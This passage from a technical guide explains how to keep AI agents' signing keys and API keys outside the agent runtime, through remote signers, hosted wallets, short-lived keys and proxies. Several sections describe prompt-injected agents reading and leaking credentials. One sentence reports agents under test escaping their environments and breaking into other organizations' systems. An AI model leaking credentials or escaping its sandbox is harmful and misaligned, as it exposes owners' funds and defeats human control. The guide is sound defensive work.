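| Public nonce | 2^2 = 4 | 2^6 = 18 | *R* = 4 × 18 = 3 |
| Partial signature | 2 + 4 × 3 = 3 | 6 + 4 × 5 = 4 | *s* = 3 + 4 = 7 |

The signature is the pair *R* = 3 and *s* = 7. To check it, the verifier computes *g*^*s* and *R* × *y*^*c* and accepts if they match:

- *g*^7 = 128 = 13 mod 23
- *R* × *y*^4 = 3 × 81 = 243 = 13 mod 23

They match because adding the partial signatures adds the secret shares "in the exponent". The full private key would be 3 + 5 = 8, but neither party ever computes it. (*R* and *y* are both 3 only because the nonce shares also happen to add up to 8.)

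Real Schnorr schemes use enormous numbers and compute the challenge *c* by hashing *R*, the message and usually the public key. If *c* were always 4, anyone could pick a value for *s* and work backwards to an *R* that passes the check, without any share of the key. The signature also wouldn't be tied to a message.

They also have to protect the nonces. Suppose party A reused its nonce share of 2 with a challenge of 5. Its new partial signature would be 2 + 5 × 3 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. Subtracting the old partial signature, 3, leaves 3, which is A's secret key share. Real schemes need fresh, secret nonces for every signature, and rules that stop one party from choosing its nonce to exploit what the other has already revealed.

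Splitting the key between the runtime and a co-signer protects against someone who steals one share, but it protects against misuse only if the co-signer checks each request independently. If the co-signer signs whatever the runtime sends, or accepts the runtime's own statement that the owner approved the transaction, a hijacked agent can still get a bad transaction signed. The co-signer has to read the actual transaction and apply limits that the runtime can't change.

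### Hosted agent wallets in 2026

In May, the wallet company Cobo (2026) announced an agent wallet that uses a split key, with one share on the agent's machine and the other on Cobo's servers. Cobo says its servers check each transaction against the wallet's policies and join in signing only if it passes. The owner can also "pair" the wallet with a phone app, which creates a second pair of shares, one on the phone and one at Cobo, for transactions the owner makes directly.

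Pairing greatly changes what the co-signer checks. Under Cobo's terms of service (Cobo, 2026), until pairing, an agent owns its wallet, has no spending restrictions and gets automatic approval for its requests. Cobo's server still has to co-sign, but this does little to stop a hijacked agent. Cobo says this state is only for testing and warns against keeping real assets in an unpaired wallet. After pairing, the agent can act only under a "pact", a set of permissions the owner has approved in the app.

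Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took the opposite approach. Its earlier wallet service for developers used split keys, but the version described in *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* keeps each key in a TEE, in this case an AWS Nitro Enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. Coinbase's *Security* describes an enclave with no permanent storage, external network connection or administrator login. Requests enter through a single local channel. The enclave checks the caller's signature, decrypts the wallet key, signs the transaction and returns the result.

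The caller authorizes requests by signing with a Wallet Secret, a second private key. If the developer puts the Wallet Secret in the agent's runtime, an attacker can steal it there. If the attacker also has the API key that each request needs, they can then use another computer to request signatures without the wallet key leaving the enclave. So even when the wallet key is hosted, the developer has another key to keep out of the runtime.

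A key in an enclave may still be exportable. Coinbase says programs can export wallet keys if the developer has given their API key the Export permission. In Coinbase's *Export EVM account*, the caller supplies an encryption key and gets back the wallet's private key in encrypted form. This protects the wallet key in transit, but an attacker who makes the call can decrypt it. A runtime doesn't need the Export permission for everyday signing.

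Coinbase also offers a simpler wallet for agents, which keeps the keys in Coinbase's infrastructure. In Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email, and the owner can cap spending per session and per transaction. An agent that can read its owner's email might be able to log in by itself, so if someone hijacks such an agent, the caps matter more than the code.

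MetaMask launched an agent wallet in June 2026, according to The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026). Its two modes give very different protection. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a "server wallet" with keys in a TEE, where the service can check a transaction for known threats and wait for the owner's approval before signing. In the other mode, the owner supplies the wallet's recovery phrase through an environment variable, which commands the agent runs can usually read.

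Even in server mode, the wallet's command-line program keeps session data in a file on the agent's machine. MetaMask restricts that file's permissions, but an agent runtime that uses the same account can still open it. MetaMask says the damage is limited because the agent can reach only a dedicated wallet, not the owner's main one.

In an earlier reference design, the account key's security depends heavily on the credential left with the agent. In MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), the client signs its requests with an "agent key", while a separate account key controls the money. The account key is stored in a database outside the enclave, encrypted with the agent key. Anyone holding the agent key can also request an export and decrypt the result. If the agent key is in the runtime, an attacker who copies it can get the account key too, unless the enclave's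 policy forbids exports. Even then, someone with both the agent key and a copy of the database could decrypt the account key without using the enclave.

MetaMask acknowledges part of this problem. It considers a TEE no more secure than direct access to the key if the secret that controls the TEE is in the same environment as the agent. It values the TEE mainly for policy checks, such as spending limits and lists of approved recipients. The TEE has another advantage if key exports are off, because the owner can cancel a stolen credential but not a stolen blockchain key. MetaMask decided against splitting the key because of the added complexity and delay, which it estimates at 4 to 5 seconds per signature with five parties.

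MetaMask and Coinbase both call their agent wallets "self-custody", although the keys are on the companies' servers, so the term doesn't reliably indicate where a key is kept. Owners can learn more by asking what credentials the runtime needs in order to request a signature, and whether it can use the same credentials to export the key.

### If the signer or its operator is compromised

An attacker who takes over a daemon that keeps the key in software can copy the key, so the owner is no better off than if the runtime had leaked it.

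If the key is in a TPM or HSM, the attacker can use it only while they have access to the signer. They can still collect signatures to use later, so the owner should find out what the signer signed during the break-in. Short expiry times limit this risk.

The most serious risk with an enclave may be that an attacker or dishonest employee gets a hosted wallet to run updated enclave code that releases the keys. Attestation can prevent this if only code with an approved measurement can decrypt the keys. But if the operator alone approves measurements, customers still have to trust the operator. To avoid that, an outside reviewer would need to inspect the code, reproduce its measurement and be able to block an unapproved version.

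A split key handles this case better. An attacker who takes over Cobo's servers gets only Cobo's share and can't sign alone, although they can switch off the policy checks. If they also control the agent's machine, they can sign anything. Cobo says an attacker would have to compromise both systems "simultaneously", which is true only if the parties regularly replace their shares. Otherwise, an attacker could steal one share in March and the other in June.

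Owners may have little recourse if an operator fails. Cobo limits its total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. MetaMask offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month, but only on eligible transactions that its checks marked as safe.

### If the signer is unavailable

When the signer stops, the agent can't make new authenticated requests. Keeping a spare key in the runtime for emergencies would undo the separation, because an attacker could steal the spare or take the signer offline to make the runtime use it.

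A second signer is safer but can cause problems if the two signers keep separate records. Cosmos says only one live signer may use a validator's key, because two signers with separate records could sign conflicting blocks. Separate records also weaken spending limits. If two signers each allow an agent 500 dollars a day, a hijacked agent can spend 1,000 dollars a day.

Ganesan's design also rules out simply copying the key to a backup signer. Each signature includes a counter that must always increase, and a service that receives an old value treats the key as cloned and revokes it. A backup with an out-of-date counter would therefore lock the agent out. Registering a second key for the backup in advance is better, and is also the usual protection against the failure of a chip that holds a non-exportable key.

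An ordinary blockchain account can't switch to a new key, because its address is derived from the public key. If the only copy of the private key is lost, the money can't be recovered. This is one reason wallet companies offer key export, even though it creates a copy that an attacker could steal. Fireblocks' *Full Key Takeover (Export private key)* recommends export as a way for users to keep their funds if the wallet company goes out of business. Privy, another wallet provider, lets an application require two parties to authorize an export, so that neither can take the key alone.

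Customers also need a way to export their key if the operator cuts them off. Cobo can suspend a customer at any time without notice, though it promises in its terms that the owner can export the key without its help. It is hard to see how this would work if Cobo's servers were gone. One share of a 2-of-2 key is not enough to recover it, and the agent's share can't be combined with the phone's because they belong to separate pairs. The export process in Cobo's manual also begins with a request to Cobo's service, and that request must be approved before the parties re-share the key.

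An owner who wants to be sure of that exit would have to export the key while Cobo is still running. But anyone with the exported key can then move the funds without Cobo's checks, as Cobo's *Key export* warns. The manual also describes an export in which the agent rebuilds the key on its own machine. This may give the runtime the complete key, which Cobo's design is meant to keep from it, so an owner should rebuild the key on a clean, offline computer instead.

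## Must every request go through the signer?

When a signer outside the runtime signs every request, the agent has to wait for it each time and stops working when the signer is down. The service receiving the request must also be able to check signatures, but many services accept only an API key. To avoid this wait, an owner can give the runtime a short-lived signing key. For a service that accepts only an API key, the owner can keep the key in a proxy, which adds it to requests after they leave the runtime.

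### A short-lived key in the runtime

The runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory. An issuer outside the runtime signs a statement that the public key belongs to this agent until a certain time. The runtime then signs its own requests and attaches the statement. The verifier checks the statement with the issuer's public key and the request with the public key in the statement.

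AAuth, the protocol in which agents identify themselves by signing their requests, uses this structure. In the latest draft, Hardt gives every running copy of an agent its own identifier and signing key. A server called the agent provider issues the statement, known as an agent token. Its main fields look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://agents.example",
  "sub": "aauth:support7@agents.example",
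  "cnf": { "jwk": (the agent's public key) },
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790003600
}
```

The `cnf` field ties the token to a key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. The token expires after one hour. A service can download the provider's public keys once and then check tokens without contacting the provider again. The service also doesn't need to register the agent first.

AAuth works wherever the agent's private key is kept. If the owner puts it in a separate signer, the result is remote signing again. Keeping it in the runtime is faster, but then the protection depends on how quickly the key expires and who can renew it.

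### Durable and ephemeral keys

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance*, recommends two keys for most agents. The durable key identifies one installation of the agent to its provider and signs only renewals. It typically lasts for months or years, according to an earlier draft, Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Bootstrap*. The ephemeral key signs the agent's requests and lasts as long as one agent token, typically an hour. Renewal has five steps:

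1. The runtime generates a new ephemeral key pair.
2. The durable key signs an endorsement that names the new public key.
3. The runtime signs the renewal request with the new ephemeral key and attaches the endorsement.
4. The provider checks both signatures, looks up the installation, and applies its policy, such as whether the account is still active.
5. The provider returns an agent token for the new key. The runtime discards the old key at the next renewal.

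Only step 2 needs the durable key, so a signer outside the runtime can do it. An agent that makes 1,200 requests an hour would then contact the signer once an hour instead of 1,200 times. If the agent renews its one-hour key after 30 minutes, it can keep working through a signer outage of almost half an hour.

On phones, Hardt puts the durable key in the secure chip and the ephemeral key in the app's memory. The guidance for desktop programs and server workloads, which include many AI agents, is still marked "TBD". An agent hosted under its owner's domain uses one key both to issue agent tokens and to sign requests. If that key is in the runtime, anyone who steals it can issue new tokens, so the expiry of the old ones offers no protection. The owner could instead keep this key in a signer and use it only to issue tokens for ephemeral keys.

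For server workloads, the issuer can be an identity service run by the hosting platform. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends existing standards such as SPIFFE. A SPIFFE system checks information about a program and where it is running, then issues a credential and key that expire soon, so the runtime needs no long-lived key. But, as with attestation, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can pass these checks and keep renewing its key.

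### What a stolen short-lived key is worth

If the shop's agent gets a one-hour key at 12:00 and an attacker copies the key and its token at 12:10, the attacker can sign requests on another computer for the remaining 50 minutes, plus any allowance the service makes for clock differences. A key with lifetime *L* stolen at age *t* stays usable for *L* − *t*. If stolen after 10 minutes, a 15-minute key would stay usable for another 5 minutes, and a 24-hour key for another 23 hours and 50 minutes.

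In fifty minutes, the attacker could make 3,000 refunds at one per second. At the shop's limit of 500 dollars each, those refunds would be worth 1.5 million dollars, so the service also needs a limit on the total. If the agent's permissions allow it, the attacker could also create a new API key that works long after the stolen key expires.

Revocation can shorten the time a thief has, but only at services that are notified. In AAuth, the agent provider reports a revoked agent token to the user's *person server*, which handles the user's consent. That server must then refuse further requests made with the token. It should also tell services to reject the permissions it has issued to the agent, which last an hour at most. If the shop receives this notice at 12:25, the thief has had 15 minutes instead of 50.

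A service that accepts agent tokens directly receives no such message, so the stolen key works there until 13:00 unless the service blocks the agent. Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours for agent tokens partly for this reason, and a shorter one where access must end immediately. Kasselman and colleagues treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Relying on expiry seems reasonable for an agent that reads documentation, but an hour may be far too long for one that can issue refunds.

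Key expiry does little while an attacker controls the runtime, because they can copy each new key. They can also generate a key pair on their own computer and have the runtime send the public half to the signer for endorsement, since the signer can't tell which machine has the private half. Endorsements should expire within a minute or so, or an attacker could collect them and use them to renew access later. With that precaution, the attacker's access lasts at most about one token lifetime after the owner regains control. If the attacker steals the durable key itself, they can keep renewing until the provider cancels the installation.

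Short-lived keys work best against accidental leaks. Many leaked secrets keep working for years, but a key that expires after an hour soon becomes useless to anyone who finds it in a log or public repository.

Frequent key changes also make old requests harder to check. If the shop investigates a refund a year later, the agent provider may have withdrawn the public key that verifies the agent token. Hardt recommends that services needing long-term evidence store the signed request, the token, the result of the original check and a trusted timestamp.

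### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

Many services already use OAuth access tokens, which are normally bearer secrets. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties such a token to a key pair. The client proves to the authorization server that it has the private key, and the server then records the public key's fingerprint in the token or alongside it.

For each request, the client signs a proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The service verifies the proof's signature, then checks that the public key matches the fingerprint and that the other values match the request. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so it wouldn't stop a compromised gateway from changing a refund's amount.

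DPoP adds little protection if the runtime holds both the token and the private key, because an attacker can copy both and create valid proofs elsewhere. Daniel Fett's *DPoP Attacker Model* notes that DPoP doesn't protect a token in this case, at least without a server nonce, a fresh value from the server that the client must include in the proof. A nonce stops an attacker from using proofs prepared in advance, because the attacker can't predict its value, but an attacker who has the key can still get a nonce from the server and sign it.

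Making a key non-exportable only prevents it from being copied. IETF's *RFC 9449*, which defines DPoP, notes that a stolen token is unusable on its own when the key can't be exported, but that malicious code running inside the client can still use the token there. A hijacked agent can do the same if its runtime can request DPoP proofs from a secure chip.

Hardt considers DPoP the right choice for adding proof of possession to existing OAuth systems. With DPoP, an agent must first get a token from the service's authorization server, while an AAuth agent can identify itself in its first request to an unfamiliar service.

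### A proxy for services that accept only an API key

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because the keys are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to any identity. An agent's owner usually can't change which credentials a service accepts, but can still keep the API key in a proxy outside the runtime, under another user account or on another machine.

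Suppose the shop's service accepts only the API key `shop-key-7`. A refund works like this:

1. The owner stores the API key in the proxy and links it to `api.shop.example`.
2. The runtime sends the proxy a refund request without the key.
3. The proxy identifies the agent and checks the action and the amount against its limits.
4. The proxy adds the header `Authorization: Bearer shop-key-7` and sends the request to `api.shop.example` over an encrypted connection.
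5. The proxy removes any copy of the key from the reply and returns the rest to the runtime.

The owner must set the destination in step 1. If the runtime could choose it, a hijacked agent could request `attacker.example`, and the proxy would send the API key to the attacker. Redirects create the same risk, because a service can answer a request by pointing the caller to another address. The proxy should refuse redirects to other hosts, or at least remove the key before following them. It should also verify the service's certificate, so that an impostor on the network can't collect the key.

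Restricting which host the proxy can reach may not be enough. If that host's API can create new keys, a hijacked agent could request one through the proxy and receive it in the reply. The proxy should therefore allow only the methods and paths the agent needs.

Replies can also contain the original key. A debugging page may return the request headers it received, or an error message may include the rejected key. Janee, a tool that manages secrets for AI agents, searches replies for known secrets and removes them. An exact search would miss an encoded copy. In Base64, a common way to write data as text, `shop-key-7` becomes `c2hvcC1rZXktNw==`. It is safer for the proxy to return only the fields the agent needs, such as the refund's number and status.

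Janee can also run command-line programs for an agent, but this weakens the separation between the agent and the secrets. Janee's vendor describes a "runner" beside the agent that holds no secrets and an "authority" on a trusted machine that holds them all. To run a command, though, the authority sends the decrypted secret to the runner, which puts it in the command's environment. If the agent's account can read that environment, a hijacked agent can copy the secret. The permission to run the command expires within seconds, but a copied GitHub token may work for months. A proxy that makes the request itself never has to send the secret to the agent's machine.

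The agent can also bypass the proxy if it has another route to the internet. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model*, a vendor's article, warns that an agent could find or bring its own token and contact a service directly, without the proxy's checks or logs. For example, an attacker could inject the API key for their own account, along with an instruction to upload customer records there. The owner should block direct connections, and the proxy should replace any credential the runtime supplies.

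The API key is still a bearer secret at the proxy and the service. Anyone who copies it from the proxy's memory, the service's logs or a gateway that decrypts the traffic can use it from any machine. An HSM can't prevent this as it can for a signing key, because the proxy has to send the API key itself with every request. The proxy does make a leaked key easier to replace, since the owner has to change it in only one place.

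### Choosing between them

| | Remote signing | Short-lived key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can copy from the runtime | Any signatures or tokens the signer has returned, but not the key | A key that works until it expires, typically within an hour | Replies from the service, but not the API key unless a reply contains it |
| What a break-in at the outside component yields | The signing key, or only its use if hardware holds it | The power to endorse new keys, and the durable key if hardware doesn't hold it | The API key |
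| Delay | One exchange with the signer for each request | One exchange for each renewal | An extra stop for every request and reply |
| What the service must support | Signature checks | Signature checks and trust in the issuer | Nothing beyond its API key |
| Whether something outside the runtime can check each action before the service gets it | Yes, if the signer reads the whole request | No, only each renewal | Yes, if the proxy reads the whole request |

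An attacker may also be able to copy the runtime's login for the remote signer or proxy and use it from another machine.

The last row of the table matters most for a hijacked agent. An AAuth agent provider sees only enrollments and renewals, because services verify tokens without contacting it. The person server can decide which permissions an agent gets, but it isn't involved in each later request. If a runtime with a short-lived key signs a $400 refund that should have been $40, only the service can stop it. This may be enough if the service enforces good limits of its own.

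Remote signing is better for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as refunds, software releases and cryptocurrency transfers. It is often the only practical option for an ordinary blockchain account, which can't switch to a new key every hour. A short-lived key is reasonable for frequent, low-risk requests, such as searching a catalog, especially if the service also enforces strict limits.

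The proxy is the practical choice when a service accepts only an API key. If the service also accepts signatures, remote signing offers the same checks without giving the service a reusable secret.

An owner can also combine the designs. The shop's agent could read orders with a short-lived key and send refunds through a signer. The service would then have to reject refunds signed with the short-lived key, or a hijacked runtime could use that key to avoid the signer's checks. AAuth allows a service to set different requirements for different operations, so the shop could accept an agent token for reading orders and require a separate permission for refunds. It would have to grant that permission only to the signer's key.

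## What goes wrong when agent and signer share an environment?

Remote signing works only if the runtime can do nothing to the signer except send it requests. In a merged environment, where the agent and the signer share a process, user account, container, enclave or administrator rights, the runtime can do much more. It may be able to copy the key. Even if it can't, it may be able to change or bypass the signer's checks, which is easier to overlook. For example, an attacker who gets around the 500-dollar refund limit can have larger refunds signed even though the key never leaves the TPM.

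### One process

Some signers, such as the library version of the Agent Auth client, are libraries that the agent's program loads. A malicious package in the runtime shares the signer's memory and can read a software key from it. Even if the key is in a TPM, the package can call the signing function directly and skip the code that checks the refund limit.

Adding more checks to the same program doesn't help much. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit, describes local agents such as OpenClaw as pipelines in which every stage has the same privileges on the host. Nothing inside the program stops a fault in one component from affecting the others. Ganesan lists exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which settings files in a code repository bypassed coding agents' trust prompts. He blames controls that ran inside the agent, where repository content could disable them.

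The owner should therefore run the signer as a separate program that accepts only a few kinds of request. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a separate "kernel" that holds the keys and gives the agent's code only opaque handles. The handles don't protect the keys if the kernel runs in the agent's process, because the agent's code can then read the keys from memory.

Running the signer in a separate process isn't enough by itself. Agents often start local MCP servers as subprocesses, usually under the same user account, so a signer packaged as an MCP server can easily end up running under the agent's account.

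### One user account

ssh-agent takes requests through a socket, a local connection point that only the current user can open. But OpenSSH's *ssh-agent(1)*, the program's manual page, warns that this socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Root is the administrator account. Any other program the user runs can also request signatures, including the agent and everything it starts.

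When the agent and signer share an account, the agent can often reach more than the signer's socket. It may be able to open the signer's settings, its logs and the file that holds its HSM login. It may also be able to stop the signer and start a modified copy that accepts any amount.

In *How We Discovered That AI Agents Can’t Be Trusted With Keys*, written with two AI agents, Jorgensen (2026) describes a small case at home. One agent, Jorgenclaw, ran in a container and posted to Nostr, a social network where a key pair is the user's identity. Its key was in a file in Jorgensen's home directory, which he had also made available inside the container. He then realized that Claude Code, a second agent running under his own user account, could open the same file.

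Jorgensen moved signing to a daemon and gave the container only the daemon's socket and a small client program. This kept the key from Jorgenclaw, but probably not from Claude Code. The daemon runs as a service under Jorgensen's account and loads the key from his desktop keyring, which often releases secrets to any program the user runs. While he was building a signing daemon, a library printed the full key in an error message, which went to a system log that the AI could read.

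To separate the agent and signer, the owner should give the signer its own account and let only that account open the signer's key, program files, settings and logs. Ideally, the owner should also give the agent its own account, separate from the developer's everyday one.

### Why it is hard to identify the calling process

A signer with its own account still has to decide which requests to accept. For a local connection, the operating system can usually report the caller's user account and process number. On a phone, each app normally has a separate identity, so the signer can use this information to tell which app is calling. On a desktop, a text editor, an agent and a malicious install script may all run under one account, so the account alone doesn't distinguish them.

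Ganesan proposes that the signer itself launch the agent and sign only for that process and its descendants. Where the operating system supports it, the signer would also check the program's code signature, which shows who published the program and that nobody has changed it.

Both checks have gaps:

- **Descendants:** If the agent installs a malicious package, the install script really is a descendant of the agent. If the signer accepts only the agent's main process, the script may be able to start the normal client program or pass a request through the agent.
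- **Process numbers:** The operating system reuses a number after a process ends. A signer that looks up the number too late may inspect a different program from the one that sent the request.
- **Code signatures:** Many agents are scripts run by a general-purpose program such as Python or Node.js. The signature may identify only that program, which can run malicious scripts too.

An administrator can defeat all of these checks, as Ganesan acknowledges, and like attestation they don't detect a prompt injection.

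A signer can identify an environment more reliably than a process. The owner can run the agent in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the signer can treat every request from that machine as the agent's. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines with their own attestation for this purpose. The signer still wouldn't know which program inside the machine made a request, but it could distinguish those requests from ones made by the developer's programs outside it.

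### One container or a shared mount

A container gives a group of processes its own view of a machine's files, processes and network. It can protect the rest of the machine from the agent, but it doesn't protect a key inside the same container.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company made this mistake in its hosted agent service. At first, one container held the program that calls the model, the session log, the code the model wrote and credentials. To steal the credentials, a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

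Anthropic decided not to rely on giving each token fewer permissions, because a more capable model may find ways to do harm with a limited token. Instead, it moved the program that calls the model out of the container and put most credentials in a vault outside it. A proxy now fetches a credential when a tool needs one. The new layout also reduced the median wait for a session's first output by roughly 60%, because the model no longer has to wait for a container to start.

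Git works differently in that service. When Anthropic sets up the container, it uses a repository's access token to download the code, then connects the token to the local Git remote, the saved address Git uses to exchange changes. Git often keeps this address, including any token in it, in a plain file. Anyone who copies the approach should check that the agent can't find the token there.

Pluto Security, a security vendor, confirmed in an outside review that credentials in Anthropic's vault never enter the container. It also found that the service's network controls worked, but that the default setting allows full outbound internet access. With that setting, a hijacked agent could send a key or token anywhere if the separation failed.

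Separate containers can also share too much. Jorgensen's original setup used a shared mount, a folder or file that the owner makes available inside a container. Kubernetes manages containers in groups called pods, and containers in a pod can share a process namespace, which lets them see each other's processes. According to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, they can then see each other's files, environment variables and any passwords passed to programs as arguments, all protected only by ordinary Unix permissions. Those permissions may not help if both containers run as root.

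The owner can avoid this by running the signer in a separate pod, under another account, with no shared folders. If the agent and the signer must communicate through a local socket, the folder they share should contain only that socket. The agent also shouldn't have access to the socket that controls the container software, because it could use it to open or replace the signer's container.

### One enclave

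*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes a deployment in which one trusted execution environment (TEE) contains an agent, its memory, its credentials and the policy checks on its tools. The TEE prevents a cloud operator from reading the key, but it doesn't protect the key from the agent, because the hardware only blocks access from outside the protected memory and the agent runs inside it.

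Suppose the shop's agent and its signing key are in the same enclave, and a customer's email contains a prompt injection. The enclave has to admit the email because the agent's job is to read it. The model then uses a tool to open the key file and sends the contents out in an ordinary reply. The processor works correctly at every step. Forough and colleagues make the broader point that a TEE doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking data of any kind through its outputs or tool calls.

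The type of TEE affects how likely this is. Intel SGX protects selected parts of a program, so a developer can put only the signer inside. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. That makes it easy to move an existing agent into a TEE, but its shell, packages and keys end up in the same virtual machine. The protection may also make an attack harder to notice, because monitoring software on the host can't read the protected memory.

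Attestation doesn't solve this problem. Forough and colleagues note that the enclave will still attest correctly if someone added a backdoor to the runtime before the processor measured it. An accurate measurement of a merged enclave therefore shows that the key is in the same place as the agent's code, but not that the code is safe.

The signer needs its own enclave. The agent can run outside it or in a second enclave, which can also protect the agent's code from the host, as Ganesan's AL3 requires. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that creates isolated areas inside a larger protected machine. These areas could separate an agent from a signer within one TEE.

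After the split, the signer must treat everything it receives from outside as untrusted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of an enclave that stores a table and uses an index outside the enclave to find rows. If the enclave doesn't check the index's result, the host can make it return the wrong row. A signer has the same problem when a runtime specifies which key to use. It must check that the key belongs to the agent making the request, or one customer's agent could sign with another customer's key.

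This kind of bug has appeared in published enclave code. A security analysis called TeeRex found that a sample program for Intel SGX accepted a memory address from the host without checking it. The host could use this to forge a session and choose the key that the enclave used to encrypt the user's data.

### Shared administrator rights

A signer still shares an environment with the agent if the agent can administer it, even when the signer runs on another machine and its key is in an HSM. For example, a coding agent may have its owner's cloud login, or be able to change a repository from which new versions of the signer are installed automatically. The agent could then raise the refund limit from $500 to $50,000, turn off logging, or install a signer that approves everything. The HSM would still keep the key from being copied, but it would sign every request.

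Zealynx, a firm that audits blockchain software, calls a related problem "identity inheritance". If a wallet's signer runs under a broad identity, such as a role that many automated tasks share, an attacker who takes over any of those tasks may be able to control the signer too.

The people or systems that administer the signer should therefore use credentials that the agent can't reach. This also applies to backups, software updates and the account that can reset those credentials. An agent may propose a change to the signer's policy but shouldn't be able to approve or install it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends a separate approval channel, such as a hardware wallet, when an agent requests a higher spending limit or permission to use a new contract.

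Sambrook and Sovio's system separates administration from signing. The agent can see tools for listing keys and requesting signatures, but not the tools that set up a session and its limits. Hiding a tool keeps the model from choosing it, but malicious code on the machine might still call it. The signer should therefore also require a login that only the operator has. Their threat model excludes a compromised operating-system kernel, so the design offers no guarantee against an attacker who controls the kernel.

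### A second route to the same key

Even a well-isolated signer is of little use if the agent can reach its key another way. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, the signer checks each request before it uses a key in a hardware device. But they also show how a single line in the OpenSSH settings lets ordinary SSH and Git use such a device without going through the signer.

If a developer turns on this setting for the key that the agent uses through the signer, the agent can run `git commit` and OpenSSH will get a signature from the device. The key is as hard to copy as before, but the signer never receives the request, so it can't apply its limits or log anything.

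A developer might do this because the prototype's own tool for signing commits doesn't produce signatures that Git can verify. It signs the commit's contents and message, but not the complete commit object that Git expects. Sambrook and Sovio leave Git-compatible signatures to whoever deploys the system. Until someone adds them, the direct route may be the easiest way to get them.

Sambrook and Sovio say the two routes must never share a key. They recommend storing one key for people's tools and another for the agent, either as separate objects in the device or in slots with different PINs. They also recommend keeping the OpenSSH settings off any machine the agent can reach. Different PINs help only if the agent can't read the developer's PIN or use a session the developer has already unlocked.

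The same problem can arise without special hardware:

- The developer's ssh-agent may still have the agent's key loaded.
- An old copy of the key may be in a backup or a previous configuration file.
- A cloud key service may allow several roles to use one key.
- The online service may still accept an API key that the owner meant to replace with signatures.

In the last case, the attacker doesn't need the signing key. The move to a signer is complete only when the owner has revoked the old credentials and the service rejects them.

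### When a local signer is enough

A separate machine for the signer costs money and needs maintenance, and the agent can't sign when the network connection to it fails. A signer on the same machine avoids these problems and responds faster. It can also use a TPM or other hardware to keep a readable key off the agent's disk.

Cosmos accepts a local signer where cost is a constraint, and also considers one reasonable if the validator is behind a sentry node, a separate machine that handles connections to the public network. An AI agent can't be shielded from untrusted input in the same way, because reading web pages and emails is often its job. A firewall in front of the agent is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe.

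Running a local signer under a different account from the agent's is enough to keep the key from malicious skills, install scripts, prompt injections and credential stealers that have only the agent's privileges.

An operating system's boundary between agent and signer isn't enough to stop someone who gains administrator rights or exploits a bug in that system. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got beyond their intended test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Owners should therefore expect attacks on the boundary, possibly from an agent that no outsider has hijacked.

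A local signer seems reasonable for commits to a personal project or a wallet that holds little money. For software releases or large payments, a separate host probably costs little compared with the damage an attacker could do.

### How to check that the separation is real

An architecture diagram shows only the intended design, so an auditor should test the running system. The tests should run with the agent's exact account, container and cloud login, and use a key that no real service accepts.

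| Possible merge | What to check | What shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One process | Which programs load the signing library or log in to the HSM | The agent's process does either |
| One user account | Whether the agent's account can open the signer's key, settings or logs, or restart it | Any attempt succeeds |
| One container or shared mount | Shared folders and the pod's process settings | A shared folder contains more than the socket, or the agent can see the signer's processes |
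| One enclave | The software included in the attested measurement | The agent's tools or packages are in the signer's enclave |
| Shared administrator rights | Every identity that can change, update or restore the signer | The agent can use one of them, directly or through an automated system |
| Second route | Whether the agent can sign a new message while the signer is off | It gets a valid signature |

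*KEP-495* names two Kubernetes settings to check. `ShareProcessNamespace` lets containers in one pod see each other's processes, so it should be off if the agent and signer share a pod. `HostPID` lets a container see all processes on the machine, so it should be off for the agent's pod if the signer runs on the same machine.

The last test in the table is simple and can find routes that nobody thought to list. It has to use a new message, because the runtime may have kept an old signature. It can miss a route that was unavailable during the test, such as a hardware token that the developer had unplugged. Searching the disk for key files is also useful, but it can't detect a second route that uses the same key inside the hardware.

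Auditors can also compare the signer's log with the service's records. If the service accepted 1,204 signatures from the agent's key and the signer recorded only 1,200, the other four need an explanation. They may have been made without the signer, or someone may have deleted entries from its log. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype uses ordinary logs, which an attacker with enough access could edit, and they recommend protecting the logs in production.

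Ganesan proposes a hash chain for this purpose. The signer computes *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), where *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is a hash function. It includes the latest hash in each signed message, so the services that receive those messages have their own evidence of the log's state. If an attacker later changes record 41, *h*₄₁ and every hash after it will change and no longer match the values that services received.

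An administrator could still stop the signer or make it write false new records. Ganesan's design includes a regular signed message that shows the signer is running, so a long silence would reveal that it had been stopped. A false record would be harder to detect, and an auditor would have to compare it with what the service actually did.

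## How does the signer know which session is asking?

A signer in its own environment often serves several sessions at once. A developer may have three coding agents running, and a company may run one signer for hundreds of customers' agents. Each session has its own permissions, so the signer has to identify which session sent a request before it can check whether to sign.

### Three separate bindings

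Session binding has three parts, and a signer can get one right while missing the others:

| Binding | What it establishes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller to session | Which session sent the request | An agent uses another session's key and permissions |
| Session to permissions | What that session may have signed | An agent that should only read orders gets a refund signed, because another of the shop's agents may issue refunds |
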